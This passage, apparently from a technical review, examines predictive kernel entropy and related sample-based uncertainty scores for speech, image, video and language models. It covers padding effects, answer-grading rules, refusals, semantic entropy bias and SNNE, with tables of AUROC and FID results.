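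The way the kernel compares raw waveforms may be part of the cause. If the real recording has an average absolute value of 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, a silent clip of the same length differs from it by 0.05 per time step on average. A good reading with unrelated timing differs by more, because its peaks and troughs fall in different places. For two independent signals with bell-shaped distributions of values, the average difference is about 1.4 times as large, or 0.07. The table compares a model that always generates silence with one that always generates good readings with unrelated timing.

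| Outputs | Similarity to one another | Similarity to the recording | Entropy | Kernel score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | 0.951 | −1 | −0.902 |
| Good readings | 0.932 | 0.932 | −0.932 | −0.932 |

By this measure, silence is more similar to the recording than a good reading is. The good readings still get the better kernel score, but only because the score penalises outputs that are all alike. The silent model has lower entropy and a worse score, as in the experiment. A clip that stops too early behaves partly like a silent one, because zeros fill the missing time. This may explain the results from early in training, when the clips were very short. It could also contribute to the later correlation between sentences, if some sentences produce shorter or quieter clips than they should.

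Padding can also distort the entropy by making the model look more certain when one clip has an obvious fault. Suppose ten good readings last three seconds each, with the same loudness and unrelated timing as in the table, so the entropy is −0.932. If one of them fails to stop and runs for six seconds, the other nine need three seconds of zeros, where any two of them agree perfectly. The kernel averages the difference over the full six seconds, so the entropy falls to −0.961. Padding lowers the similarity of two readings that are otherwise in step, but here it raises the average similarity.

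A user should therefore find out whether bad speech has higher or lower entropy before using entropy to flag it. One way is to generate clips for a few hundred sentences, have listeners mark those with wrong, missing or repeated words, and compare the entropy of the marked sentences with that of the rest. The kernel score on waveforms is a poor substitute for listeners, because it includes the entropy and depends so much on timing. Comparing clip lengths also helps, since a clip much shorter or longer than the others is suspicious whatever the entropy is.

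If the relationship is reliably negative, the user could flag the sentences with the lowest entropy. But if it comes from silence and padding, a different voice or padding rule might reverse it, so the user would have to repeat the check after changing either.

Aligning the clips before comparing them would remove much of the timing problem. *Bayesian Speech Synthesizers Can Learn from Multiple Teachers* (2025) does this when measuring how much several readings of the same text differ. It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the readings so that matching sounds line up. It also compares spectrograms, which record the strength of each frequency band over time, instead of waveforms. But a similarity calculated after this alignment is not always positive semi-definite, so it may not be a valid kernel. An embedding map for speech avoids this problem.

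Better comparisons between samples would probably still miss some errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) examined uncertainty about each token in text-to-speech models that generate speech one token at a time. Some errors, such as skipped characters in text with complex repetitions, came with high uncertainty. In other cases, uncertainty fell even though the output was wrong. Token uncertainty doesn't measure the spread between clips, but a model that is confident when it makes an error will often make the same error in the next sample.

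### Larger models and comparisons by content

The models in these experiments were small even for 2024, and the kernels compared raw pixels and waveforms. Later studies used larger generators and compared outputs by content. Three of them measured the spread of a single model's outputs, as predictive kernel entropy does, but none tested predictive kernel entropy itself.

In *UMPIRE*, Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) tested two models, AnyGPT and NExT-GPT, that can generate text, images and audio. They gave the models captions of photographs and sounds, and sampled several outputs for each caption. They measured image quality with the CLIP score. CLIP encodes both images and text as vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and its caption's vector. CLAP provides a similar score for audio.

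Lau and colleagues found that higher uncertainty went with lower quality for both images and audio, and that the correlation was stronger than for the other uncertainty scores they tried. The negative sign in the Glow-TTS experiment is therefore not a general property of audio, although their recordings were mostly everyday sounds, not sentences read aloud. They say their calculation was similar to the one they used for question answering, where they sorted inputs by uncertainty and averaged the error within groups. If they did the same here, the correlation for individual inputs is probably weaker, because averaging removes much of the noise.

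The UMPIRE score adds two quantities. One measures how widely the outputs spread in the model's own embedding space. The other is the average of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each sampled output. This average estimates 1 − Σ pᵢ², which is the exact-match kernel entropy plus 1. UMPIRE therefore contains a version of kernel entropy, but computing it requires the model's probabilities, whereas predictive kernel entropy needs only the outputs.

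*Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results. Its method changes the prompt in ways that should preserve its meaning, generates an output for each version and has another model describe each output in words. A language model then groups descriptions with similar meanings, and the score is the Shannon entropy over the groups. The table compares the method's AUROC for detecting faulty outputs with that of a version of semantic entropy that leaves the prompt unchanged.

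| Type of output | Generator | Uncertainty-o | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Stable Diffusion | 0.595 | 0.508 |
| Video | VideoFusion | 0.611 | 0.547 |
| Speech | AnyGPT | 0.535 | 0.481 |
| 3D point clouds | RGB2point | 0.511 | 0.436 |

Every AUROC was so close to chance that none of these scores would reliably flag errors, and the speech result is especially discouraging. The written descriptions may be part of the problem, since they can easily omit a mispronounced word or a strange pause. Sorting a few outputs into groups is also crude. Zhang and colleagues found that five samples worked best in a test on questions about videos, but five outputs can form only seven patterns of group sizes. A kernel on embeddings would give a finer scale and wouldn't need the descriptions, but it might not do better, because the spread of the outputs may itself be a weak sign of error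 for these models.

When the prompt varies, the outputs are no longer independent draws from one distribution, so the score also measures the model's sensitivity to wording. Including that sensitivity seems useful here, since the AUROC was higher with varied prompts for all four types of output.

In *How Confident are Video Models?*, Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025) tried to separate uncertainty caused by a vague prompt from uncertainty caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. The prompt "A cat doing something", for example, allows many different correct videos. Their method, S-QUBED, has a language model write ten more specific versions of the prompt, then generates ten videos for each. The spread among videos for the same version is meant to show what the model doesn't know, and the spread among the versions shows how vague the original prompt was. The digit experiments lacked this distinction,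 so high entropy there could simply mean that people write a digit in many ways.

To measure the spread among ten videos, Mei and colleagues turn each into a vector of length 1 and fit a von Mises-Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the surface of a sphere. The standard way to fit its width uses only the length of the average vector, and a shorter average means a wider distribution. Predictive kernel entropy with a cosine kernel depends on the same length. The two measures should therefore rank sets of ten videos in the same order when they use the same embedding map, which makes this part of S-QUBED nearly equivalent to kernel entropy.

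Mei and colleagues tested the method on Cosmos-Predict2, an openly available video model, and reported that total uncertainty was lower for prompts on which the model was more accurate. The method takes a lot of computation because each prompt required 100 videos. They could not run the test on Google's Veo 3, which allowed only 5 to 20 videos a month.

### Disagreement between versions of a model

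Other studies compare versions of a model with different weights, much as distributional variance does, but without training an ensemble. In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025) make slightly altered copies of one trained model. This lets them rate a single image, which predictive kernel entropy can't do.

Jazbec and colleagues keep the diffusion model's random noise the same and change the weights, so any difference between the images comes from the weights. To decide how much to change the weights, they use a Laplace approximation, which estimates the range of weights that fit the training data about equally well. They apply it only to the network's last layer.

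1. Generate an image from some random noise with the original model.
2. Draw five new sets of last-layer weights and generate another image with each, starting from the same noise.
3. Turn all six images into vectors with CLIP.
4. Fit a normal distribution to the vectors and take its entropy as the uncertainty of the original image.

This method needs no retraining, but the user must have the model's weights and some of its training data. Jazbec and colleagues used 1% to 2% of that data. They also suggest that a measure based on pairwise distances could replace the entropy in the last step, so a kernel average would fit there.

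One experiment tested whether uncertainty could filter out bad images. Two models, ADM and UViT, each generated 12,000 images, and the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty were kept. These were scored by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, so lower is better.

| How they chose the 10,000 images | FID, ADM | FID, UViT |
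|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.31 | 9.46 |
| BayesDiff, an earlier method that compares pixels | 11.20 | 9.16 |
| Generative uncertainty | 10.14 | 7.89 |
| Realism score | 9.76 | 8.24 |
| Generative uncertainty and realism together | 9.54 | 7.60 |

The realism score measures how close an image is to real ones, not how uncertain the model is. Combining it with generative uncertainty worked better than using either alone, which suggests that they detect somewhat different faults.

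Comparing images by content mattered a great deal. When Jazbec and colleagues applied their method to pixels instead of CLIP vectors, it gave high uncertainty to images with cluttered backgrounds and low uncertainty to images with plain ones, whatever their quality. They judged this imprecisely, by looking at the images at each end of the ranking, but it is still a good reason not to use a pixel kernel on photographs. Keeping the ADM images to which the model gave the highest likelihood also favoured simple images with clean backgrounds, and it gave an FID of 11.86, worse than choosing at random.

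Filtering by uncertainty also slightly reduced the variety of the images. For UViT, a measure of how much of the range of real images the collection covers fell from 73.8% to 71.9%. Some object classes had higher average uncertainty than others, so the filter removed more of their images. A user who needs every class could rank the images within each class instead.

Generating the five extra images takes 250 runs of the network, on top of the 50 for the original image. Generating only one extra image, with half as many denoising steps, took 25 runs and gave an FID of 10.36 for ADM, still clearly better than random.

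*EMoE* (Berry, Brando and colleagues, 2025) reduces computation further by estimating uncertainty before an image is generated. It uses a mixture-of-experts model with four experts, or sets of weights, taken from existing image generators. Such a model normally combines its experts' results, but *EMoE* sends the same prompt and noise through each expert separately, runs one denoising step and measures the variance between the four internal results. This variance is proportional to the average squared distance between pairs of results, so it resembles kernel entropy in form. However, the method compares experts rather than random outputs, and it needs access to the inside of the model.

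On 40,000 English prompts, the average CLIP score was only slightly higher for the quarter with the lowest uncertainty (31.58) than for the quarter with the highest (31.22). The method did better with a larger change in the input, when prompts were translated into Finnish, which the model handled badly. The average CLIP score was 16.41 for Finnish prompts and 31.39 for English ones, and uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.739. This AUROC measures how well uncertainty distinguishes the languages, not how well it distinguishes good images from bad ones.

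The Finnish results suggest that the method detects more than the language of the prompt. "Pizza" is the same word in Finnish and English, and 47% of the Finnish prompts containing it were in the lowest quarter for uncertainty. Images from these prompts often matched the text better than images from other Finnish prompts. Across 25 languages, average uncertainty and average CLIP score correlated at −0.79.

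The check adds about a second to the 3.6 seconds that the model normally takes to generate an image, and a user can reject a prompt before generating anything. Berry and colleagues estimate that training a comparable ensemble from scratch would take about 150,000 GPU-hours per expert. The saving depends on the model's experts being different enough, because nearly identical experts will agree even on prompts that the model handles badly.

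## Text: predicting wrong answers to questions

Gruber and Buettner tested whether kernel entropy could distinguish questions a language model got wrong from those it got right. Higher entropy was associated with wrong answers, and kernel entropy usually identified them better than five other scores did. But the models were small by today's standards, and the rule for deciding which answers were right has since been heavily criticized.

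### The test on OPT models

Gruber and Buettner tested six sizes of OPT, a family of open language models that Meta released in 2022: 125 million, 350 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They left out the 30-billion version because it needed too much computation. The test used 7,983 questions from CoQA, which the model answers from a passage in its prompt, and 17,943 from TriviaQA, which it has to answer from what it learned in training.

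Most of the set-up, including the code, came from Kuhn and colleagues. Gruber and Buettner sampled 20 answers per question for CoQA and 10 for TriviaQA, at a temperature of 0.5. They computed kernel entropy from e5-small-v2 embeddings of the answers, using the RBF kernel, and compared its AUROC with that of five other scores.

| Score | What it measures | Uses the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
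| Predictive entropy | Average negative log-probability of the sampled answers | Yes |
| Normalised entropy | The same, divided by answer length | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | Shannon entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning | Yes |
| p(True) | Probability of "True" when the model is asked if its answer is correct | Yes |
| Lexical similarity | Average word overlap between pairs of sampled answers | No |

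Kernel entropy had the highest AUROC in almost all combinations of model and dataset. Gruber and Buettner plotted these results without printing the values, so it is hard to tell how large its lead is. In their abstract, they write that kernel entropy predicts performance better than existing baselines, without mentioning the exceptions.

Gruber and Buettner note that p(True) depends strongly on the model's abilities. A model with 125 million parameters is probably not very good at checking its own answers, so beating p(True) on OPT is weak evidence of how the two scores compare on a strong model. Kernel entropy also drew on what its encoder, e5-small-v2, learned about language from separate training data. Semantic entropy similarly used an entailment model, but predictive entropy and normalised entropy used only OPT's probabilities, so some of kernel entropy's lead over those two may come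 from the encoder.

### The test without an embedding model

The contiguous-subsequence kernel counts shared runs of two tokens. It needs no encoder, so the natural comparison is with lexical similarity, which uses RougeL. RougeL measures word overlap, but it isn't a kernel because it isn't always positive semi-definite. The table gives the AUROC of both methods.

| Model | CoQA, subsequence kernel | CoQA, lexical similarity | TriviaQA, subsequence kernel | TriviaQA, lexical similarity |
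|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.593 | 0.535 | 0.520 | 0.582 |
| OPT-350M | 0.623 | 0.591 | 0.602 | 0.577 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.678 | 0.629 | 0.657 | 0.656 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.700 | 0.618 | 0.653 | 0.648 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.710 | 0.638 | 0.702 | 0.668 |
| OPT-13B | 0.700 | 0.641 | 0.692 | 0.644 |

The subsequence kernel did better than lexical similarity in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Gruber and Buettner say it strongly outperforms lexical similarity, which is fair for CoQA, where it leads by 0.03 to 0.08. On TriviaQA, it clearly lost with the smallest model and nearly tied with two others, and its average over the six models is 0.638, against 0.629 for lexical similarity.

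Short answers may explain the smaller lead on TriviaQA. If each word is a token, "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" share no run of two tokens, so the subsequence kernel gives them a similarity of 0. RougeL gives them 0.5 for the shared surname. Answer length doesn't explain why the order reversed only with the smallest model, but the subsequence kernel's AUROC was close to chance with that model anyway.

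### What counts as a right answer

To compute an AUROC, someone has to mark every answer right or wrong. With tens of thousands of questions, Gruber and Buettner used an automatic rule from Kuhn and colleagues, which is also based on RougeL:

RougeL = 2 × LCS/(length of answer + length of reference).

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. An answer counts as right if its RougeL with the reference answer is above 0.3.

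Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". The two texts share one word and have seven words in total, so RougeL is 2/7, or 0.29, and the rule marks the answer wrong. "The capital is Paris" has a RougeL of 2/5, or 0.40, and counts as right. When the reference is a single word, the rule rejects any correct answer longer than five words.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which re-examined methods for detecting hallucinations, gives examples of both kinds of mistake. The reference answer for when *Pride and Prejudice* was written is "1813", but a full sentence naming Jane Austen and giving 1813 as the publication date has a RougeL of only 0.15. In the other example, "23 episodes" has a RougeL of 0.5 with the reference "24 episodes", so the rule accepts a wrong number.

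Gruber and Buettner cite a check by Kuhn and colleagues, in which the rule matched human judgement 89% of the time on CoQA and 96% on TriviaQA. Those rates would be good enough if the mistakes were random. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for this case. If a fraction p of the marks is flipped at random, the AUROC changes from A to

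A(1 − 2p) + p.

If right and wrong answers were equally common, a true AUROC of 0.80 would fall to 0.73 at CoQA's error rate and 0.78 at TriviaQA's. Every score would move towards 0.5, but their order would stay the same given enough questions.

### When the label and the score share a bias

The rule marks long answers wrong much more often than short ones, so the mistakes in these examples are not random. Any uncertainty score that rises with length will therefore look better than it is.

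Suppose a model gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and half of each group are long. Length doesn't help find errors here, so its true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the marking rule marks every long answer wrong and judges the short ones correctly. It marks 50 answers right, all short, and 150 wrong, of which 100 are long. A score based only on whether an answer is long ranks the 100 long answers above every answer marked right, and the 50 short answers marked wrong tie with those marked right. Its measured AUROC is (100 + 25)/150 = 0.83.

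Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that any bias shared by the score and the marking rule distorts the ranking of scores in this way. They also tested eight uncertainty methods with seven marking rules, on four models and four datasets. Changing only the marking rule changed the order of the methods. Baselines that used only the answer's length did well under rules based on word overlap or embeddings, but came last when another language model judged the answers.

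*The Illusion of Progress* found a similar reversal with models newer than OPT. It sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1 from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). It marked a separate low-temperature answer for correctness in two ways, by the RougeL rule with the same 0.3 threshold and by asking GPT-4o mini. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral on TriviaQA with no example answers in the prompt.

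| Score | RougeL marks | Language model's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.929 | 0.673 |
| Perplexity | 0.843 | 0.627 |
| Eigenscore | 0.775 | 0.652 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.726 | 0.707 |

Perplexity is based on the average log-probability per token, and Eigenscore on the spread of the model's internal vectors across samples. Counting words looks far better than semantic entropy at predicting wrong answers when answers are graded with RougeL, but semantic entropy has the highest AUROC of the four methods when a language model does the grading.

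The study's most quoted result is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC with Mistral on Natural Questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is the difference divided by the lower value. Relative to the starting value, the drop is 31%, which still turns an apparently excellent score into a poor one.

Long-winded answers caused much of the disagreement between the two grading methods. Without examples in the prompt, Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA was 29% when graded by the RougeL rule and 65% when graded by the language model. With five examples of short answers in the prompt, the figures were 54% and 70%.

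This makes the OPT results somewhat less suspect than the Mistral ones. A rule that agrees with people 89% or 96% of the time can't be marking half of the correct answers wrong if correct answers are reasonably common. But on CoQA, among other datasets, Ielanskyi and colleagues found that word-overlap rules and language-model judges rank uncertainty methods differently. An 11% error rate is also large enough to matter when the leading scores are only a few hundredths apart.

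The rule may not have favoured kernel entropy. Predictive entropy tends to rise with answer length, as the rule's mistakes do, and lexical similarity uses RougeL itself, so the rule might instead have favoured these two measures. Kernel entropy could also benefit, since longer answers have more room to vary in wording, though shared words can also make their embeddings more similar. Marking the OPT answers again with a language model would show which effect was larger.

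### Language models as judges

Most recent studies give a language model the question, the reference and the answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. Santilli and colleagues had four people rate each of 450 answers, and found that language-model judges agreed with them best. A stricter version of RougeL agreed second best. It checks only whether the whole reference appears in the answer, so extra words don't lower the score, but a model can pass by listing several guesses.

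In *The Illusion of Progress*, three people rated each of 200 answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.72 between the human ratings and the language model's, and 0.14 between the human ratings and RougeL's. The researchers picked answers on which the language model and RougeL disagreed, so the gap is much wider than it would be for ordinary answers.

A judge also needs instructions that suit the question. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) used separate prompts for questions with one correct answer and questions with several. It compared the judge with a human annotator on 150 answers for each of three question types and found close agreement.

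Language-model judges add some noise, since a different model or prompt can change the verdict. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC can reach 0.04, and that averaging over four judges roughly halves it. A lead of 0.02 measured with one judge is therefore weak evidence that a method is better. Santilli and colleagues add that a language model shouldn't be both the judge and part of the uncertainty score, because its mistakes would then affect both the verdicts and the score.

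Researchers can also cherry-pick the marking rule that makes a score look best. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 scores and counted how often each ranked in the top three on a dataset. When they averaged several language-model judges, the score based on the least probable token in an answer ranked in the top three 12.5% of the time. When they chose the marking rule most favorable to that score, this rose to 50%. For answer length, the figure rose from 31% to 56%.

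Answer length may still carry information about correctness. *The Illusion of Progress* tested Llama with example answers in the prompt and a language model as judge, and reports an average AUROC of 0.773 for semantic entropy and 0.751 for the standard deviation of the lengths of ten sampled answers. For Mistral, the same length measure scored only 0.610, but average length scored 0.713, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. Santilli and colleagues ranked length last, but they used the length of a single answer, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both kinds of length score are worth including as baselines in tests of kernel entropy, since they take almost no extra computation once the samples exist.

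### Evidence from newer models

OPT models only continue text, whereas current models are also trained to follow instructions, and many reason at length before they answer, so the OPT result may not carry over to them. Later work has done little to update it. Gruber's 2025 thesis reports the same experiment, and *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* compares its score with five others but not with predictive kernel entropy. Walha, Gruber and colleagues include kernel entropy in their tests, but only to evaluate a method for separating two kinds of uncertainty. Other work compares new similarity-based scores with semantic entropy. For example, *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) does this for Phi-3 and Llama 3.

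The closest large test is *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026). They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are all well behind the leading models of late 2026 but far stronger than OPT. For each question, they took one answer to grade and sampled ten more. One of their scores is the average cosine similarity between the graded answer and the ten samples, all embedded with all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

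Unlike predictive kernel entropy, the average similarity to the samples depends on which answer the user sees. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.6, and B and C with probability 0.2 each. If similarity is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the kernel entropy is −0.44 whichever answer the user sees, but the average similarity is 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B or C. Average similarity should therefore be better at detecting an unusual answer to a question that the model usually answers the same way.

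Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers. Two people checked 400 of its grades. One agreed with 98.8% of them and the other with 96.2%, and the two agreed with each other on 97.5%. For SimpleQA (short factual questions) and BigMath (mathematics problems), the table compares the best score computed only from the model's outputs with the best score that uses the token probabilities of a single answer.

| Model | SimpleQA, outputs only | SimpleQA, token probabilities | BigMath, outputs only | BigMath, token probabilities |
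|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.816 | 0.611 | 0.796 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.775 | 0.722 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.842 | 0.798 | 0.839 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.778 | 0.781 | 0.748 | 0.847 |

For the outputs-only columns, Chauhan and colleagues picked the best of several scores, including cosine similarity, semantic entropy and exact matching, after seeing the results. These values are therefore a little optimistic, and roughly an upper limit for cosine similarity. Even so, an AUROC of about 0.8 on SimpleQA is encouraging. These models got between 46% and 92% of the questions wrong, and comparing samples still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

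Whether sampling predicts wrong answers better than token probabilities do depends on the model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA, token probabilities were nearly useless. For GPT-4o mini on BigMath, they beat every outputs-only score by about 0.1, and they need one answer instead of eleven. Sampling is especially compute-intensive for a reasoning model, which has to produce a new chain of reasoning for each sample.

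The hardest dataset was DROP, whose questions, like CoQA's, are about a passage. On DROP, the best outputs-only score had an AUROC between 0.644 and 0.715, perhaps because models often misread a passage the same way in every sample.

Chauhan and colleagues also tested programming problems, where test cases, rather than a judge, determine whether an answer is correct. The candidate scores again included cosine similarity, with an encoder trained on code, as well as scores based on a language model's judgment of whether two programs behave identically. The best single score had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.87.

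No single score was best in every case, and combining them helped. Chauhan and colleagues trained a classifier on the outputs-only scores, using answers already marked right or wrong. It beat the best individual outputs-only score in 19 of 20 combinations of model and short-answer dataset. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on OpenR1-Math, another set of mathematics problems, the AUROC rose from 0.688 to 0.785. So embedding similarity may be worth computing even where it isn't the best score alone, although the gain from combining all the scores doesn't show how much embedding similarity contributes.

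Semantic entropy, which came closest to kernel entropy in the OPT test, also had mixed results on smaller open models. In *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026), with a language model as judge, it beat predictive entropy by 0.03 to 0.05 in all six comparisons on Natural Questions, but lost by 0.02 to 0.04 in all six on another dataset. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model that can reason but here gave only its answer. On one benchmark, the probability of that answer had an AUROC of 0.847, compared with 0.753 for semantic entropy.

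### Refusals

Instruction-tuned models often decline to answer, which creates a problem specific to scores based on agreement. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama with example answers in its prompt refused 924 of 4,150 questions from SQuAD and 692 of 3,610 from Natural Questions. The study counts refusals as hallucinations, but a model that says "I don't know" ten times in the same words has a kernel entropy of −1, the lowest possible value.

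Suppose a model gives 50 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 20 refusals, and kernel entropy separates the right answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80. If every refusal scores −1 and every right answer scores higher, counting refusals as errors lowers the AUROC to 0.48. Kernel entropy is still as good at finding false statements, since a refusal contains none. It makes more sense to remove refusals before calculating the AUROC and report how many there were. If only some of the ten samples for a question are refusals, they should stay in, because a mix of answers and refusals reflects real uncertainty.

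## Other scores computed from the same samples

In the OPT tests, kernel entropy usually predicted wrong answers better than semantic entropy and lexical similarity did. These three scores and several newer ones all start from a table of similarities between pairs of sampled answers. They differ in how they measure similarity and how they reduce the table to one number.

Many of these scores use the table only to compute sᵢ, the average similarity between answer i and all n answers, including itself. Suppose the answers are A, A, A, B and C, and similarity is 1 when two answers have the same meaning and 0 otherwise. Then sᵢ is 0.6 for each A and 0.2 for B and C.

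| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel entropy, with self-pairs | Minus the average of sᵢ | −0.44 |
| Semantic entropy, count-based version | Minus the average of log sᵢ | 0.95 |
| Number of distinct meanings | Average of 1/sᵢ | 3 |

The three formulas give different weight to isolated answers. If sᵢ falls from 1 to 0.9, answer i's contribution rises by about 0.1 in all three. If sᵢ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the contribution rises by 0.1 for kernel entropy, 0.69 for semantic entropy and 5 for the number of meanings.

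### Lexical similarity and the degree score

Nguyen and colleagues describe the degree score as an average over pairs of answers, like lexical similarity. Its similarities come from an entailment model instead of RougeL. The model classifies each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

Both scores use the formula of predictive kernel entropy with the sign reversed. Neither score's similarity measure is guaranteed to be positive semi-definite, so the theory that connects kernel entropy to the kernel score and the MMD doesn't cover them. Ranking questions by either score doesn't depend on that theory, though.

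Nguyen and colleagues tested six language models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on five question-answering datasets. They sampled ten answers per question and marked a separate low-temperature answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference reached a threshold. The degree score's average AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.82, and within 0.01 of count-based semantic entropy for every model. Lexical similarity scored between 0.75 and 0.80. They did not test an average of embedding similarities, but these small differences suggest that predictive kernel entropy would also come close to semantic entropy on these models.

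### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning instead of using a table of graded similarities. Two answers share a meaning if each entails the other. A program takes the answers one at a time and adds each to an existing group or starts a new one. The score is the Shannon entropy over the groups. The original version adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Discrete semantic entropy uses the share of answers in each group instead, so it needs no probabilities. The two versions had the same average AUROC, to two decimal places, for all six models in the test by Nguyen and colleagues.

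Grouping discards partial similarity. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, point out that semantic entropy treats "apple" and "granny smith" as no more alike than "apple" and "house". Long answers make this worse because they rarely entail each other. For Llama 3.1 on SQuAD, Nguyen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of the answers and the number of groups. If all ten answers to every question end up in separate groups, discrete semantic entropy is log 10 = 2.30 for every question, so it can't rank the questions.

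### Why ten answers give too low a semantic entropy

A sample of ten answers contains at most ten meanings, so its discrete semantic entropy can't exceed 2.30, however uncertain the model is. The table compares true values with the average estimate from ten answers, for models that choose evenly among 2 or 20 meanings.

| | 2 meanings | 20 meanings |
|---|---|---|
| True Shannon entropy | 0.69 | 3.00 |
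| Average estimate | 0.64 | 2.01 |
| True exact-match kernel entropy | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Average estimate, without self-pairs | −0.50 | −0.05 |

The Shannon estimate is too low by a larger amount for the more uncertain model, so scores at the high end are closer together than they should be. The kernel estimate is right on average for both models.

The shortfall can be large. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* used semantic entropy from 100 answers as the reference. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, discrete semantic entropy from ten answers had a mean squared error between 1.64 and 2.04, which is a typical error of 1.3 to 1.4. A correction for meanings that had not yet appeared, adapted from methods for counting unseen species, reduced the mean squared error to between 0.69 and 0.83. The reference is probably a little low too, since even 100 answers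 can miss some meanings.

Grouping mistakes can instead raise semantic entropy, which increases whenever answers with the same meaning are split into separate groups. The same study compared automatic groups with a person's groups for answers from GPT-4o mini. When the person judged all answers to a question to have the same meaning, the entailment model used in the main experiments still separated 11% of the pairs, on average. Kernel entropy isn't protected against this kind of error either, because its estimate is unbiased for whatever kernel the user supplies, even one that measures similarity poorly.

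Correcting the sampling bias affects the entropy itself more than the detection of wrong answers. *SENECA* tested several corrected estimators on five models and six datasets. Five of the estimators use quite different methods, yet their combined AUROCs were within about 0.0006 of one another. All five did better than both versions of semantic entropy, so a correction seems worth making, but the choice of correction hardly matters.

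### SNNE: a logarithm for each answer

Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy (SNNE), the score that Nguyen and colleagues propose, avoids grouping. It is

SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ),

where f is a similarity and τ is a positive constant. The inner sum adds up how similar one answer is to all the others, after an exponential that stretches the differences, and includes the answer's similarity to itself.

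Which older score SNNE resembles depends on τ. When τ is large, exp(f/τ) is nearly 1 + f/τ, so SNNE ranks questions almost exactly as average similarity does. When τ is close to 0, only pairs with the maximum similarity matter, so SNNE ranks questions by Shannon entropy over exact matches.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that SNNE is less sensitive than averages to unusual answers. With an exact-match similarity and τ = 1, the difference in sensitivity is small. If nine of ten answers agree and one doesn't, average similarity moves 20% of the way from its value when all ten agree to its value when all ten differ. SNNE moves 17% of the way, and discrete semantic entropy moves 14%.

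SNNE was tested with RougeL as the similarity and had an average AUROC between 0.80 and 0.84, which was 0.01 to 0.04 higher than discrete semantic entropy. The formula probably doesn't explain this lead. At τ = 100, SNNE should rank questions almost exactly as lexical similarity does, since both then average RougeL. Yet its reported AUROC at τ = 100 is 0.830 for Llama 3.1 and 0.834 for Phi-3, against 0.79 and 0.75 for lexical similarity. Some other difference between the two implementations probably explains the gap. The marking rule also relied on word overlap, so it may share a bias with any score built on RougeL.

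SNNE's advantage was clearer on summaries and translations, which are longer. The statistic for these tasks was the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much discarding the most uncertain outputs improves average quality. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one about 0. The table gives results for Phi-3, with quality measured by BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their embeddings.

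| Score | Summaries | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| SNNE | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Degree score | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.37 | 0.70 |

A plain average of word overlap beat discrete semantic entropy by a wide margin on summaries, as one would expect if most summaries form their own groups. Averaging similarities therefore looks safer than grouping for long outputs.

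### Two tables with the same average

Different similarity tables can have the same average. Suppose four answers form two pairs of identical answers, with no similarity across the pairs. Of the six possible pairings, two have similarity 1 and four have similarity 0, so the average is 1/3. The average is also 1/3 for a set of four answers in which every two have a similarity of 1/3.

The tables have different eigenvalues. When the answers' vectors have length 1, the eigenvalues show how the vectors' total squared length is divided among perpendicular directions. The eigenvalues add up to n, so dividing them by n gives numbers that sum to 1, like probabilities. Von Neumann entropy is the Shannon entropy of these numbers, and the determinant is the product of the undivided eigenvalues.

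| | Two identical pairs | All similarities 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive kernel entropy | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Eigenvalues | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |
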